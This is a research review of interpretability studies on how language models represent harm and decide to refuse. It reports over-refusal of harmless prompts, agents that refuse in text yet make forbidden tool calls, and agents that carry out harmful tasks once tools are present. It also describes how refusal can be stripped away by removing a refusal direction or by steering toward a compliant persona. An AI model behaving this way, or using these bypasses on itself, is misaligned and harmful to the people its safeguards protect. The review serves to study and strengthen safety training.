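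Probes trained on safety refusals identified refusals for lack of knowledge with 80% to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on refusals for lack of knowledge identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The latter probes may have learned to detect invented names, which easily separate the prompts they were trained on but don't help with prompts about real people.

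### Over-refusal

In an appendix, Joad and colleagues compared harmless prompts that Gemma refused with harmless prompts that it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the one for harmful requests, which suggests that the output alone does not determine the refusal direction. The direction for mistaken refusals also varied between datasets, although one dataset contained just 23 of them.

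Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) suggest in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* that the direction of over-refusal depends on the task. They asked models to do ordinary tasks with alarming text, such as classifying the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, activations clustered by task, and those for mistakenly refused requests stayed within their task's cluster instead of moving to the region of harmful requests.

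The researchers then computed a separate refusal direction for each task and measured how much of the whole set a single direction could account for:

| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

The average directions for correct and mistaken refusals differed much only in Llama, where their cosine similarity was 0.67, compared with 0.90 in Gemma.

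Small samples could also produce some of the variation. In the first Llama experiment, all 48 over-refusals came from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis. Maskey and colleagues found that the over-refusal directions were short, which makes sampling error larger relative to their length. If two tasks shared the same direction, but the error in each estimate was as long as that direction, the cosine similarity between the estimates would be only about 0.5.

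Steering experiments give some evidence that over-refusal is partly separate from correct refusal. Removing the general refusal direction reduced correct refusals by 45 percentage points and over-refusals by 30. A method that adjusts the steering to each task eliminated the over-refusals in the test, but it also reduced correct refusals from 65% to 30%.

The two kinds may become more alike closer to the output. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) plotted activations from Llama 2 7B in two dimensions in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. Harmful prompts and prompts prone to over-refusal formed distinguishable groups at layer 13 but overlapped more in deeper layers. This would be consistent with the model reaching the same output by different routes, and it might explain the low similarity that Joad and colleagues measured about halfway through Gemma. But groups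 that overlap in a two-dimensional plot can still be separate along the thousands of dimensions it leaves out.

Chen and colleagues also propose a way for training to cause over-refusal. For a harmless prompt, let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. One small training step on harmful examples changes m by approximately

η (g_refuse − g_help) · ḡ

Here η is the learning rate and ḡ is the average gradient (the direction of change in the model's weights) for the harmful examples. The gradients g_refuse and g_help are for training the model to refuse the harmless prompt and to answer it, respectively. If g_refuse is more like ḡ than g_help is, learning to refuse harmful requests also makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless one.

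This pattern appeared in Llama 2, where gradients from different harmful examples also resembled each other and lay mostly along a few directions. The harmfulness of the requests could explain the resemblance, but so could the wording of the training responses, since a model trained to answer every harmful request with "I cannot" gets nearly the same correction each time.

### Changing the form of refusals

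Training models on the same requests with different responses helps separate these explanations. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the responses in a safety dataset into a stock refusal and the reason that follows it. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, pairing the harmful requests with only the stock refusal, only the reason, or both. In two further versions, they replaced the stock refusal with "Thank you for asking!" or with one of 15 differently worded refusals.

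The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how often it went on to comply with harmful requests from AdvBench and with alarming but harmless ones from XSTest and another benchmark, OKTest:

| Responses used in training | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmless (XSTest) | Harmless (OKTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reason | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% | 48% | 44% |
| Reason only | 2% | 71% | 60% |
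| "Thank you for asking!" and reason | 2% | 44% | 46% |
| Varied refusal and reason | 2% | 55% | 55% |

Training on reasons alone greatly reduced over-refusal. Safety stayed about the same on AdvBench and four collections that included jailbreaks, although compliance on another set of harmful requests rose from 2% to 6%.

The polite opening contains no refusal, yet it caused nearly as much over-refusal as the stock phrase. A fixed opening seems to cause much of this effect regardless of its wording. When every safety response starts the same way, the model can learn to produce that opening in response to any cue that separates the safety prompts from the ordinary ones, including a word like "kill". If responses start with a reason instead, their first words depend on what is wrong with the request.

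More specific reasons helped further. Llama answered 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts after training on reasons that named the requested action, and 66% after training on reasons that used only phrases like "this kind of behavior". In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to responses to requests containing a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%. The evidence for "money" is weaker, because the model answered fewer harmless "money" questions whichever word they chose.

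They also estimated which words in a prompt most influenced the start of the response. On XSTest prompts, these words were relevant to the request's meaning in 99% of cases after training on reasons alone, but in only 9% after training on stock refusals with reasons. The researchers judged relevance by hand, and for one model.

These results suggest that uniform responses encourage a model to use simple cues. Kim and Kim didn't measure directions, so the results don't show whether the responses also change how many directions refusal needs. Labunets did find such a change with more varied openings, but in a single small model.

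Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, measured activations in larger models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: on example responses, on responses that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and with preference optimisation. In all three models, the refusal directions from example responses and preference optimisation were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training on reasoning.

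Training on reasoning also led to less over-refusal than training on example responses. The over-refusal rate on XSTest was 0.8% compared with 36.0% in Gemma, 24.0% compared with 62.4% in Qwen, and 42.8% compared with 59.6% in Llama. At the same time, the models gave fewer harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that includes jailbreaks.

In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless activations grew gradually through the network after training on reasoning, whereas it peaked in the middle layers after the other two methods. Nguyen and colleagues describe this signal as more distributed, but the size of the difference at each layer doesn't show how many directions it occupies. A model that reasons first also begins with similar text whether or not it will refuse, so its decision may just come later.

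The same problem affects a study of longer refusals. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B and two small Qwen2.5 models to respond to harmful requests with a neutral overview of the topic, then a refusal, then an ethical explanation. After a refusal direction was removed from both the trained and original models, the trained models still refused more than 90% of harmful requests, while the original models refused at most 21%.

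The researchers argue that longer responses spread the refusal signal over several dimensions. Their activation measurements are consistent with this. In the smallest Qwen model, removal shrank the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations by 38% before the new training and by 13% after it.

But the new training also added 4,289 harmful requests, and Abu Shairah and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the same requests with short refusals. The additional safety training alone might have made refusal harder to remove. The form of the response could also matter because a model that starts with an overview doesn't have to refuse until several sentences later. A direction measured before the first word may then miss much of the signal, even if a single direction still controls the refusal.

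## From detecting specific harms to a general signal of harm

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that steering along different refusal directions has much the same effect on how often a model refuses. But that effect appears near the end of the model's processing, and researchers can learn little from it about what happens earlier. In the toy comparison, Model A has one general harm detector and Model B has fifty unrelated ones, and the two differ only before the detectors' outputs are combined. To find out which of them a real model resembles, researchers have to trace a refusal back from the answer to the request.

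### A refusal traced through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but refuses to write one for cleaning with both because the mixture produces a toxic gas. Neither word is alarming by itself, so the model has to detect the danger from their combination. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this request to trace a refusal from beginning to end.

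The researchers first trained a replacement for the model's MLPs with 30 million features, most of them inactive on any given text. These resemble the features of a sparse autoencoder, but they reproduce what the MLPs add to the residual stream instead of reconstructing a single activation. For one prompt, the researchers then calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the first word of the answer, "I", which opens most of Claude's refusals. The resulting attribution graph shows which features drive which others.

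In the graph for the bleach and ammonia request, the refusal develops in four steps:

1. Features for cleaning, bleach and ammonia respond to the words of the request.
2. They activate features for the dangers of mixing cleaning chemicals.
3. Those activate features for harmful requests in general.
4. The harmful-request features activate refusal features, which make "I" more likely.

The graph also contains features for warning the user, which the refusal features normally inhibit. To check the graph, the researchers suppressed groups of features in Claude itself:

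| Suppressed features | Claude's response |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | It writes the advertisement and adds a warning later |
| Harmful requests | It writes something closer to a public safety announcement |
| Conversation between a human and an assistant | It warns the user immediately instead of refusing |

When the researchers suppressed the harmful-request features, Claude could still recognise the specific danger and warn about it. Here the general features mainly lead to refusal, while the knowledge behind the warning lies in more specific features. If the general features governed all of Claude's behaviour, suppressing them should have removed the warning as well as the refusal.

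A second example shows the same connection between specific and general features. Lindsey and colleagues hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words, and Claude at first spelled it out without treating the request as harmful. When they activated a feature for making a bomb at that point, the harmful-request features became active. But they had to set the feature to ten times the strength it reached later in the same answer, so the connection may be weaker in normal use.

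Claude also refuses when it doesn't know the answer. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude doesn't recognise the name, so it apologises and explains that it can't find a record of such an athlete. This answer depends on "can't answer" features, which are active by default in conversations. Features for well-known names inhibit them. Both kinds of refusal open with "I apologize", but different features lead to them, as the simple-output reading predicts. The graphs don't show whether the two groups of features point in similar directions.

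Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are cases where it worked. The stand-in reproduces the model imperfectly, and it doesn't explain why attention draws on some tokens and not others. In the bomb example, an important part of the eventual refusal seemed to act through attention and did not appear in the graph.

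The suppression tests are also harder to interpret than the table suggests, because the researchers set features to minus two or three times their normal strength. This goes beyond switching the features off and may put the model in a state that no prompt produces. The changes in Claude's answers are still good evidence that these features matter, but not that the graph includes every route to the refusal.

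### How specific harms feed a general signal

Lindsey and colleagues estimated how features typically connect across many texts, not just within a single prompt. They traced the inputs to a general harmful-request feature back to features for particular subjects, such as assassination, criminals and blackmail. These specific features respond mostly to ordinary web text, whereas the general ones respond when a user asks an assistant for something harmful.

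They suggest that a model learns many separate kinds of harm from web text, and that fine-tuning then connects them to general harmful-request features that trigger refusal. In the toy models, this corresponds to Model B with later layers that treat the sum of the fifty detectors as a sign of harm. Both readings would then be partly right, because the model would have a general category of harm, but one that covers only the harms that training had connected to it.

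Even the general signal of harm may be several signals. Across 200 harmful prompts, the researchers found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals, and these fell loosely into several groups by meaning. They concluded that the mechanism is more complicated than one linear classifier.

The evidence that fine-tuning makes the connections is indirect. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on the kind of text used in pretraining. But a dictionary learns the features that its training text activates. Ordinary web pages rarely contain requests to an assistant for help with blackmail, so such a dictionary could lack refusal features even if the model had them. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning would be a better test.

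### Refusals before refusal training

In 2024, comparisons of base and chat models showed that language models can refuse harmful requests even before fine-tuning. On 100 harmful requests, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models.

Adding the chat models' refusal directions to the base models made the base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests and many harmless ones. In Qwen and Gemma, the base models' own refusals depended on the same direction, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that was already there. The evidence for LLaMA 1 was weaker, because its refusals did not depend on a direction in the same way.

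One possible explanation is that recent base models' training data include ChatGPT's refusals from the web. How developers prepared the training text could also matter. Google filtered unsafe content out of Gemma 2's data, and the developers of Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, added examples of instructions and answers. LLaMA 1, whose training data predate ChatGPT, still refused about half of the harmful requests, but bluntly and briefly. Steering often made it respond that it didn't understand or didn't know how to help.

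The way a prompt describes the speaker also affects how often a base model refuses. Pythia 12B, a base model whose training data also predate ChatGPT, refused only 13% of harmful requests in a plain format. It refused all of them when the prompt introduced a polite and helpful AI assistant, although many of these refusals were incompetent. A base model generates a likely continuation of a text, and an assistant in a text is more likely to refuse a harmful request than a criminal's accomplice is.

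Reblitz-Richardson found weak similarity between the base and chat directions in OLMo-3 7B, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthens existing connections in some models and builds mostly new ones in others. In either case, the hypothesis that fine-tuning connects separate harms for the first time is too simple for models that already refuse before fine-tuning.

### Separate features for harm and refusal

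Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a similar sequence in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven kinds of harm, they listed the features that contributed most to refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on every list. The researchers classed these as refusal features and the rest, which responded to subjects such as violence or drugs, as harm features.

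They then suppressed the harm features and measured the refusal features at the end of the prompt. As a control, they suppressed random sets with a hundred times as many features:

| Drop in refusal features | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| After suppressing harm features | 48% | 51% |
| After suppressing random features | 5% | 19% |

The refusal features therefore depend on the harm features, as they do in Claude. But about half of the refusal features' activity remained, so they must also have other inputs, possibly including harm features that the search missed.

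However, the classification can't distinguish features for general harm from features for refusal. A feature that activates on harmful requests of every kind would appear on all seven lists, so Yeo and colleagues would have counted it as a refusal feature. Their result shows that specific features feed into shared ones, but not what the shared ones represent.

They also compared plainly worded harmful requests with versions of them that another writer had disguised as harmless. When Llama answered the disguised versions, its refusal features were 40% weaker than on the plain ones, but its harm features were only 10% weaker. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models often represent requests as harmful even when they fail to refuse them. In Gemma, the refusal features were 73% weaker and the harm features 49% weaker, so the disguise also hid much of the harm.

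Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, studied the same two models and found features that seemed to act as backups. These features were inactive on a harmful prompt but became active when the researchers suppressed others, and refusal then depended on them. Such redundancy would make it hard to count harm detectors by switching them off one at a time, because a model could keep refusing after losing a detector it normally uses.

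But most of these features in Llama can't be backup harm detectors. After the intervention, 74% of them became active on the model's special tokens, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that opens the text. This marker comes before the request, so its activation contains no information about what the user asked. The reactivation is more likely a side effect of the intervention.

In Gemma, the features became active on a wider range of tokens and seem more closely related to harm. When Prakash and colleagues activated them moderately during a question about meditation, the model called meditation "a serious and potentially harmful practice". At higher strengths, it said meditation was illegal and refused to answer. This is consistent with the features signaling harm and triggering a refusal once the signal is strong enough, but they could also just promote increasingly forbidding words.

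The study also gives reasons to be careful with feature names. Three annotators labeled selected features by kind of harm, based on the texts that activated them most. Their majority labels matched the harms that activated the features only 13% of the time. Many of the features needed for refusal had automatic descriptions that linked them to punctuation or programming. Prakash and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data share only about 30% of their features. The number of harm features in one autoencoder is therefore not a reliable count of the harm categories a model uses.

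### Category signals without the general one

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusal depends only on a general harm signal or also on signals specific to categories such as fraud or hate speech. They studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using eleven categories from the dataset used for the 55 probes.

They avoided the probes' main weakness by pairing each harmful prompt with its own harmless counterpart. For example, they paired a plan for growing illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation with a plan for growing heirloom tomatoes in the same kind of operation. For each category, they computed a difference in means v_c from 100 such pairs, at the last token of the request. They computed a general harm vector v_g from another 100 pairs from all eleven categories. They then removed the component along v_g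 from each v_c, which left a category residual perpendicular to v_g in the same layer.

The researchers added each residual to harmless requests and repeated the test in which the model answers "Certainly" if a request could cause harm. The residuals for hate and violence and for adult content had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and those for malware, fraud, economic harm, political campaigning and financial advice had little effect. The order of the categories was almost the same in every model, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

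The residuals also caused some refusals, but less consistently across models. In Qwen, the residual for hate and violence raised the share of requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, yet the model refused only 1.0% of them. The residual for illegal activity raised that share by only 5.1 points but led to refusals in 7.1% of cases. This pattern couldn't occur if a single quantity controlled both judgement and refusal.

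Park and colleagues didn't compare these two effects with those of random vectors. The weak residuals partly make up for this. The researchers scaled all eleven residuals to the same length within each model, so length alone can't explain why some worked and others didn't.

The researchers' claim that the strong residuals represent harmfulness, and not only the category's subject, is less certain. Their example for adult content pairs a pornographic screenplay with a romantic drama. The resulting vector probably represents sexual content, so adding it could make the model treat an ordinary request as sexual and apply its usual standards for such requests.

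Some general harm may also remain in the residuals. Suppose that each vector has three numbers, for general harm, hate and fraud. Let the hate vector be (3, 2, 0) and the fraud vector (1, 0, 2), so that their average, the measured general vector, is (2, 1, 1). Removing the component along this average leaves

- hate: (0.33, 0.67, −1.33)
- fraud: (−0.33, −0.67, 1.33)

Both residuals are perpendicular to the measured general vector, but the hate residual still contains some general harm, while the fraud residual contains a negative amount. With eleven similar categories and the same average level of general harm, the leftover general harm would be only about 0.08, which is probably too small to explain the largest effects. However, it would favour the most harmful categories in every model, which resembles the observed order.

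In a third test, Park and colleagues added a residual at one layer and measured how closely activations in later layers aligned with those layers' general harm vectors. Most residuals increased this alignment more than five random directions did on average. This fits the sequence in Claude, in which specific features activate general ones.

However, the alignment could increase even if no later layer converted the specific signal into a general one. Suppose the general harm direction is (1, 0) in layer 10 and (0.6, 0.8) in layer 20. A residual of (0, 1) is perpendicular to the layer 10 direction, but if the residual stream carries it forward unchanged, its cosine similarity with the layer 20 direction is 0.8. A random direction would rarely align so closely, so the control doesn't rule out this explanation. To show a conversion, the researchers would have to subtract the alignment expected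 from carrying the residual forward.

A general signal of harm can exist alongside the specific ones. The ten-category readout in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* worked at the last token of the prompt, so detailed information about the harm is still present when the model is about to refuse.

Other details do become harder to read. In Sarvam-30B, the multilingual model in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, a probe identified a prompt's language with 99.6% accuracy in layer 1 but only 40% in layer 11 (chance is 17%). Harm became readable in the same middle layers, so the general signal seems to form where the model's representation of meaning depends less on language.

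### Refusal and the model's persona

Two results suggest that whether a model refuses depends on its persona, the character it presents in a conversation, as well as on harm. Claude stopped refusing when researchers suppressed its features for a conversation with an assistant, and Pythia refused far more often when the prompt introduced an assistant.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B along a direction for a compliant persona. This lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%. But 56% of Llama's steered responses were incoherent or otherwise defective, so its low refusal rate doesn't mean that it usually gave harmful help.

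To find out where the persona acts, the researchers added a refusal direction to the steered Llama. Adding it in an early layer left the refusal rate at 2.6%, while adding it in later layers raised the rate to between 42.8% and 65.5%. They concluded that the model still computes a refusal signal, but that the persona later prevents it from affecting the answer.

They also tried to restore refusals by removing the persona direction. Removing it in the same layer where they had added it brought Llama's refusal rate back to 96.8%, but this mostly undoes their own change. The results from later layers are more informative. Removing the direction two layers later restored the rate to 85.9%, and removing it four layers later restored it to 49.8%. Removing a random direction had no effect.

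These results support a late effect on refusal, but "persona" may be too broad a name for its cause. Zhong and Li found the direction by telling the model to be compliant and giving it questions that asked for facts without warnings or caveats, so it may represent less a character than an instruction to comply. The direction also points slightly away from the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama. Zhong and Li argue that this is too small for the two to cancel directly, but a long enough vector at that angle could still weaken the refusal signal considerably.

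If the late effect is real, a model could represent harm in a few general categories and still answer harmful requests because of the role it is playing. It could also lack a general category of harm and still refuse a new kind of harmful request, because refusing fits the character of a careful assistant. The second possibility complicates the most direct test of the few-categories reading.

### Training on one kind of harm and testing on another

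That test is to train a model to refuse some kinds of harm and see whether it refuses the others. A simple model of learning shows why this is informative. Suppose that fine-tuning builds a refusal signal as a weighted sum of features that the base model already has, with all weights starting at zero. One training step on a request with features f makes the weights proportional to f. A new request with features f′ then produces a signal proportional to

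f′ · f

Suppose the model has features for fraud, defamation and deception, in that order. A fraud request activates (1, 0, 1) and a defamation request activates (0, 1, 1). After one training step on fraud, the signal is 2 for fraud and 1 for defamation, even though the model hasn't trained on defamation. Without the shared deception feature, the requests would activate (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the signal for defamation would be 0. Training a model to refuse one kind of harmful request should therefore make it refuse another kind to the extent that it already represents the two similarly.

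Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, come closest to this experiment. They took a version of Mistral 7B that they had trained only to be helpful and further trained it on 500 helpful answers and 500 safe responses to a single kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. To keep other harms out of the training data, they removed harassment examples that also involved weapons and illegal-acts examples that also involved misinformation.

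Another model wrote the safe responses according to one of four sets of principles: consequentialist, deontological, based on virtue ethics, or focused on serving humans. This gave eight narrowly trained models. They were significantly safer than the original model on HarmBench as a whole and on the categories that the researchers had filtered out. For example, training on harassment made the model safer on requests involving weapons.

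The few-categories reading predicts this result, and separate harm detectors with no shared features would not produce it. But the result has at least three other explanations.

The model might have become more reluctant to answer any request, harmful or not. The 500 helpful answers make this less likely, but HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so safer results on it can't rule this out. Harmless requests that sound alarming would be a better test.

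Mistral may also have learned to refuse many kinds of harm before the experiment, as other base models did. The researchers made it helpful by training it on Alpaca, which had weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' models but left the harm signal intact. A few hundred safety examples might then have restored Mistral's earlier refusals rather than taught it new ones that extended to unfamiliar harms.

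Del Pinal and colleagues favour an explanation based on personas, in which a base model learns to imitate many characters and narrow safety training selects one with consistent ethical views. They found that models trained on consequentialist responses agreed more with consequentialist statements than with deontological ones, even though the training covered only one kind of harm.

They also used the same harmful requests with all four sets of principles, but the models' performance on held-out harms varied with the principles. The best principles for broad training were not always the best for narrow training. Because the requests were the same, the responses must have affected how far the training generalized.

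An older experiment suggests that the breadth of the training category matters. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models to interrupt harmful answers instead of refusing the request. For harmful text, their method penalises similarity between the activations before and after training:

L = max(0, cos(original activation, new activation))

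The penalty falls to zero once the new activation is perpendicular to the old one, and by then the model can no longer continue the harmful answer normally. When the researchers trained on one of six categories of harm and tested on the others, training on broad categories generalised better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. This is consistent with the model representing different harms in partly overlapping ways, but a broad category may also contain examples that resemble the test categories.

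*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses examples of one kind of harm to choose which of a model's weights to prune, then tests the pruned model on another kind. It filters the examples more strictly, using a judge model and a manual check to exclude the kind of harm being tested. The paper concludes that models use a shared mechanism to write different kinds of harmful answers. Because this mechanism is for writing harmful text, it could be general even if the way models recognize harmful requests is not.

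*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training a model to stop refusing in one domain can also make it refuse less often in unrelated domains. The effect was larger when the training targeted general safety than when it targeted cybersecurity.

These experiments need a comparison with refusals unrelated to harm. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, built a benchmark that could provide this comparison. It tests methods that make models decline questions about harmless concepts, such as rivers, and measures how far the refusals extend to related concepts. If training a model to decline questions about rivers also made it decline questions about mountains, then training a model to refuse requests about harassment could make it refuse requests about weapons even if it had no general category of harm.

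## Refusal in agents that use tools

Researchers can test refusal by asking for a new kind of harm, or by keeping the request the same and changing how the model can respond. In a test of the second kind, a user asks Qwen3 32B to book a safe hotel in Newcastle and tell clients where to meet for a drug handoff. When the prompt ends by asking for an answer in plain English, the model says that it can't assist with illegal activities. When the prompt offers hotel and email tools and ends by telling the model to use them, it looks up a hotel, emails the clients and reports success.

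The example comes from *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, a September 2026 study of eight open models. An agent is a language model that can act through tools. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which names a function and gives its inputs, such as an email's recipient and text. Software then runs the function and returns the result to the model.

Most refusal directions come from chat prompts, where the model either refuses or gives a helpful answer in prose. An agent can also comply by making a tool call. On the few-categories reading, a model that treats a request as harmful should be cautious in both settings. On the simple-output reading, safety training may have linked harm mainly to the wording of a chat refusal, and that link could fail when the model can respond with a tool call.

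Agents' failures to refuse harmful tasks are well documented. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) pairs each of 110 harmful tasks, in 11 categories, with a harmless counterpart. For example, one harmful task is to order a fake passport, and its counterpart is to report a lost passport to a consulate. Using simulated tools, the leading models of 2024 carried out many of the harmful tasks without a jailbreak.

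Newer models can also refuse in their text but make the forbidden tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found cases of this in all six models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They scored the text that followed the last tool call, so in some of these cases the model may have reversed its decision after making the call.

### Refusal rates as tools appear

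The September study presented AgentHarm's harmful requests in five conditions:

- **Conversation:** the model has no tools, and the prompt asks for an answer in prose.
- **Agent prompt:** the system prompt describes an agent and urges it to use tools, but there are none.
- **Tools visible:** the prompt lists tools but still asks for prose, and nothing urges the model to call them.
- **Tools urged:** this is the same, except that the system prompt urges tool calls.
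- **Told to act:** the prompt also tells the model to carry out the request with the tools.

| Model | Conversation | Agent prompt | Tools visible | Tools urged | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
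| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

The agent prompt alone had little effect on refusal rates. Listing the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even though the user still asked for prose, and accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop. Refusal rates in chat also poorly predicted how often models refused when told to act. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 12B refused almost equally often in chat, but Gemma refused far more often than Qwen when told to act.

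The size of the drop is less certain, because the measure changes at the same point as refusals fall. In the first two conditions, a judge model decided whether the text was a refusal. In the other three, software checked whether the model had called one of the task's functions. Looking up a hotel therefore counts as compliance, although the model could still refuse to send the emails. When the researchers let the agents continue until they finished, most refusal rates stayed close to those for a single reply, but the rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 7.5% to 31.6%.

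The refusal rates in conversation may also be too high. By the same count, the models refused between 23% and 61% of AgentHarm's harmless tasks in conversation, even excluding replies that cited only a lack of tools. These tasks require actions that a chat model can't take, so some of the refusals that disappear when models have tools may have had little to do with harm.

The models' activations also shifted along a refusal direction computed from the tool conditions. Most of the shift from the average in conversation to the average when told to act had already happened before the prompt told the model to act. However, the researchers measured this with a system prompt that urges tool calls, so the shift can't be attributed to the tools alone. The fall in refusals without any urging is better evidence that the mere presence of tools matters.

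### The harm signal when tools are present

The same study computed separate harmfulness directions for conversation and for the tool setting. The direction from conversation separated harmful from harmless requests in the tool setting with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. Much of the information about harm therefore carries over. But the cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.22 to 0.71, compared with at least 0.94 for two estimates from the same setting.

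In most models, nearly every harmful request had a lower projection onto a shared harmfulness direction when tools were present. This resembles the lower harm scores in less common languages. But the models also needed a higher projection to refuse in the tool setting, so the lower projections can't fully explain why they refused less often. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest projections, refusal rates in the two settings differed by 43 to 98 percentage points.

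One possible reason is that the tendency to call a tool competes with refusal. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) describes a single vector that controls whether a model starts a tool call, across different tools and subjects. The agent's prompt creates a tendency to call a tool, and the content of the request can suppress it. A harm signal strong enough to prevent a helpful answer in chat might therefore be too weak to prevent a tool call. The decision to act would then be another simple output with its own threshold.

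The researchers conclude that tools change how a model's perception of harm leads to refusal, but not the perception itself. Their measurements don't separate perceived harm from refusal well enough to establish this. They measured activations just before the answer, where Zhao and colleagues found that requests group by whether the model refuses them. The harmfulness and refusal directions at that point were also nearly the same, with cosine similarities at 76% to 97% of the highest value that noise in the estimates allowed. The harm measurement could therefore include much of the model's inclination to refuse.

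A smaller experiment used requests to disclose someone's private information. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99.6% of these in conversation and 0.4% when told to act, while Gemma 4 12B's refusal rate fell only from 56.4% to 48.4%. Harmful and harmless requests remained easy to tell apart in both settings. However, the researchers computed new directions for this experiment instead of applying the AgentHarm direction to the privacy requests, so they did not test whether the model uses one category for both kinds of request.

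### A chat direction that predicts unsafe calls

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether a refusal direction found in chat also controls tool calls. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request appeared once as a chat prompt, once with tools, and once with tools and extra pressure. They used fixed rules to identify unsafe calls, such as retrieving protected health information.

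All five models made unsafe calls for some requests that they had refused in chat. The table shows results without the extra pressure:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those with an unsafe call | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 0.79 |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 0.77 |

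Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low rate is less reassuring than it looks. The tool prompts are also worded differently from the chat prompts because they name particular tools, and this difference may explain part of the gap.

The last column (AUC, another name for AUROC) measures how well the projection onto the chat direction predicts an unsafe call. For Mistral, if we pick one run with an unsafe call and one without, the run with the unsafe call has the lower projection 76% of the time. That is well above chance, but a monitor that relied on it would make many mistakes. The prompts also came with different system instructions, some of which stressed safety. Those instructions could have both raised the projection and prevented unsafe calls, without either effect causing the other.

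The direction's effect on refusal differed between model families. Removing it made Command R, Mistral and Llama refuse less in chat, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. Adding it at its natural strength made Qwen refuse 33% of harmless chat requests and Llama 24%, but had almost no effect on Mistral or Gemma.

These differences may reflect the chosen directions more than the model families. Gupta and colleagues took each direction from the layer where the difference-in-means vector was longest. This favours late layers because activations usually grow with depth, and all five directions came from more than 80% of the way through the network. Only Command R's direction passed Arditi and colleagues' check that removing a direction leaves responses to harmless prompts largely unchanged.

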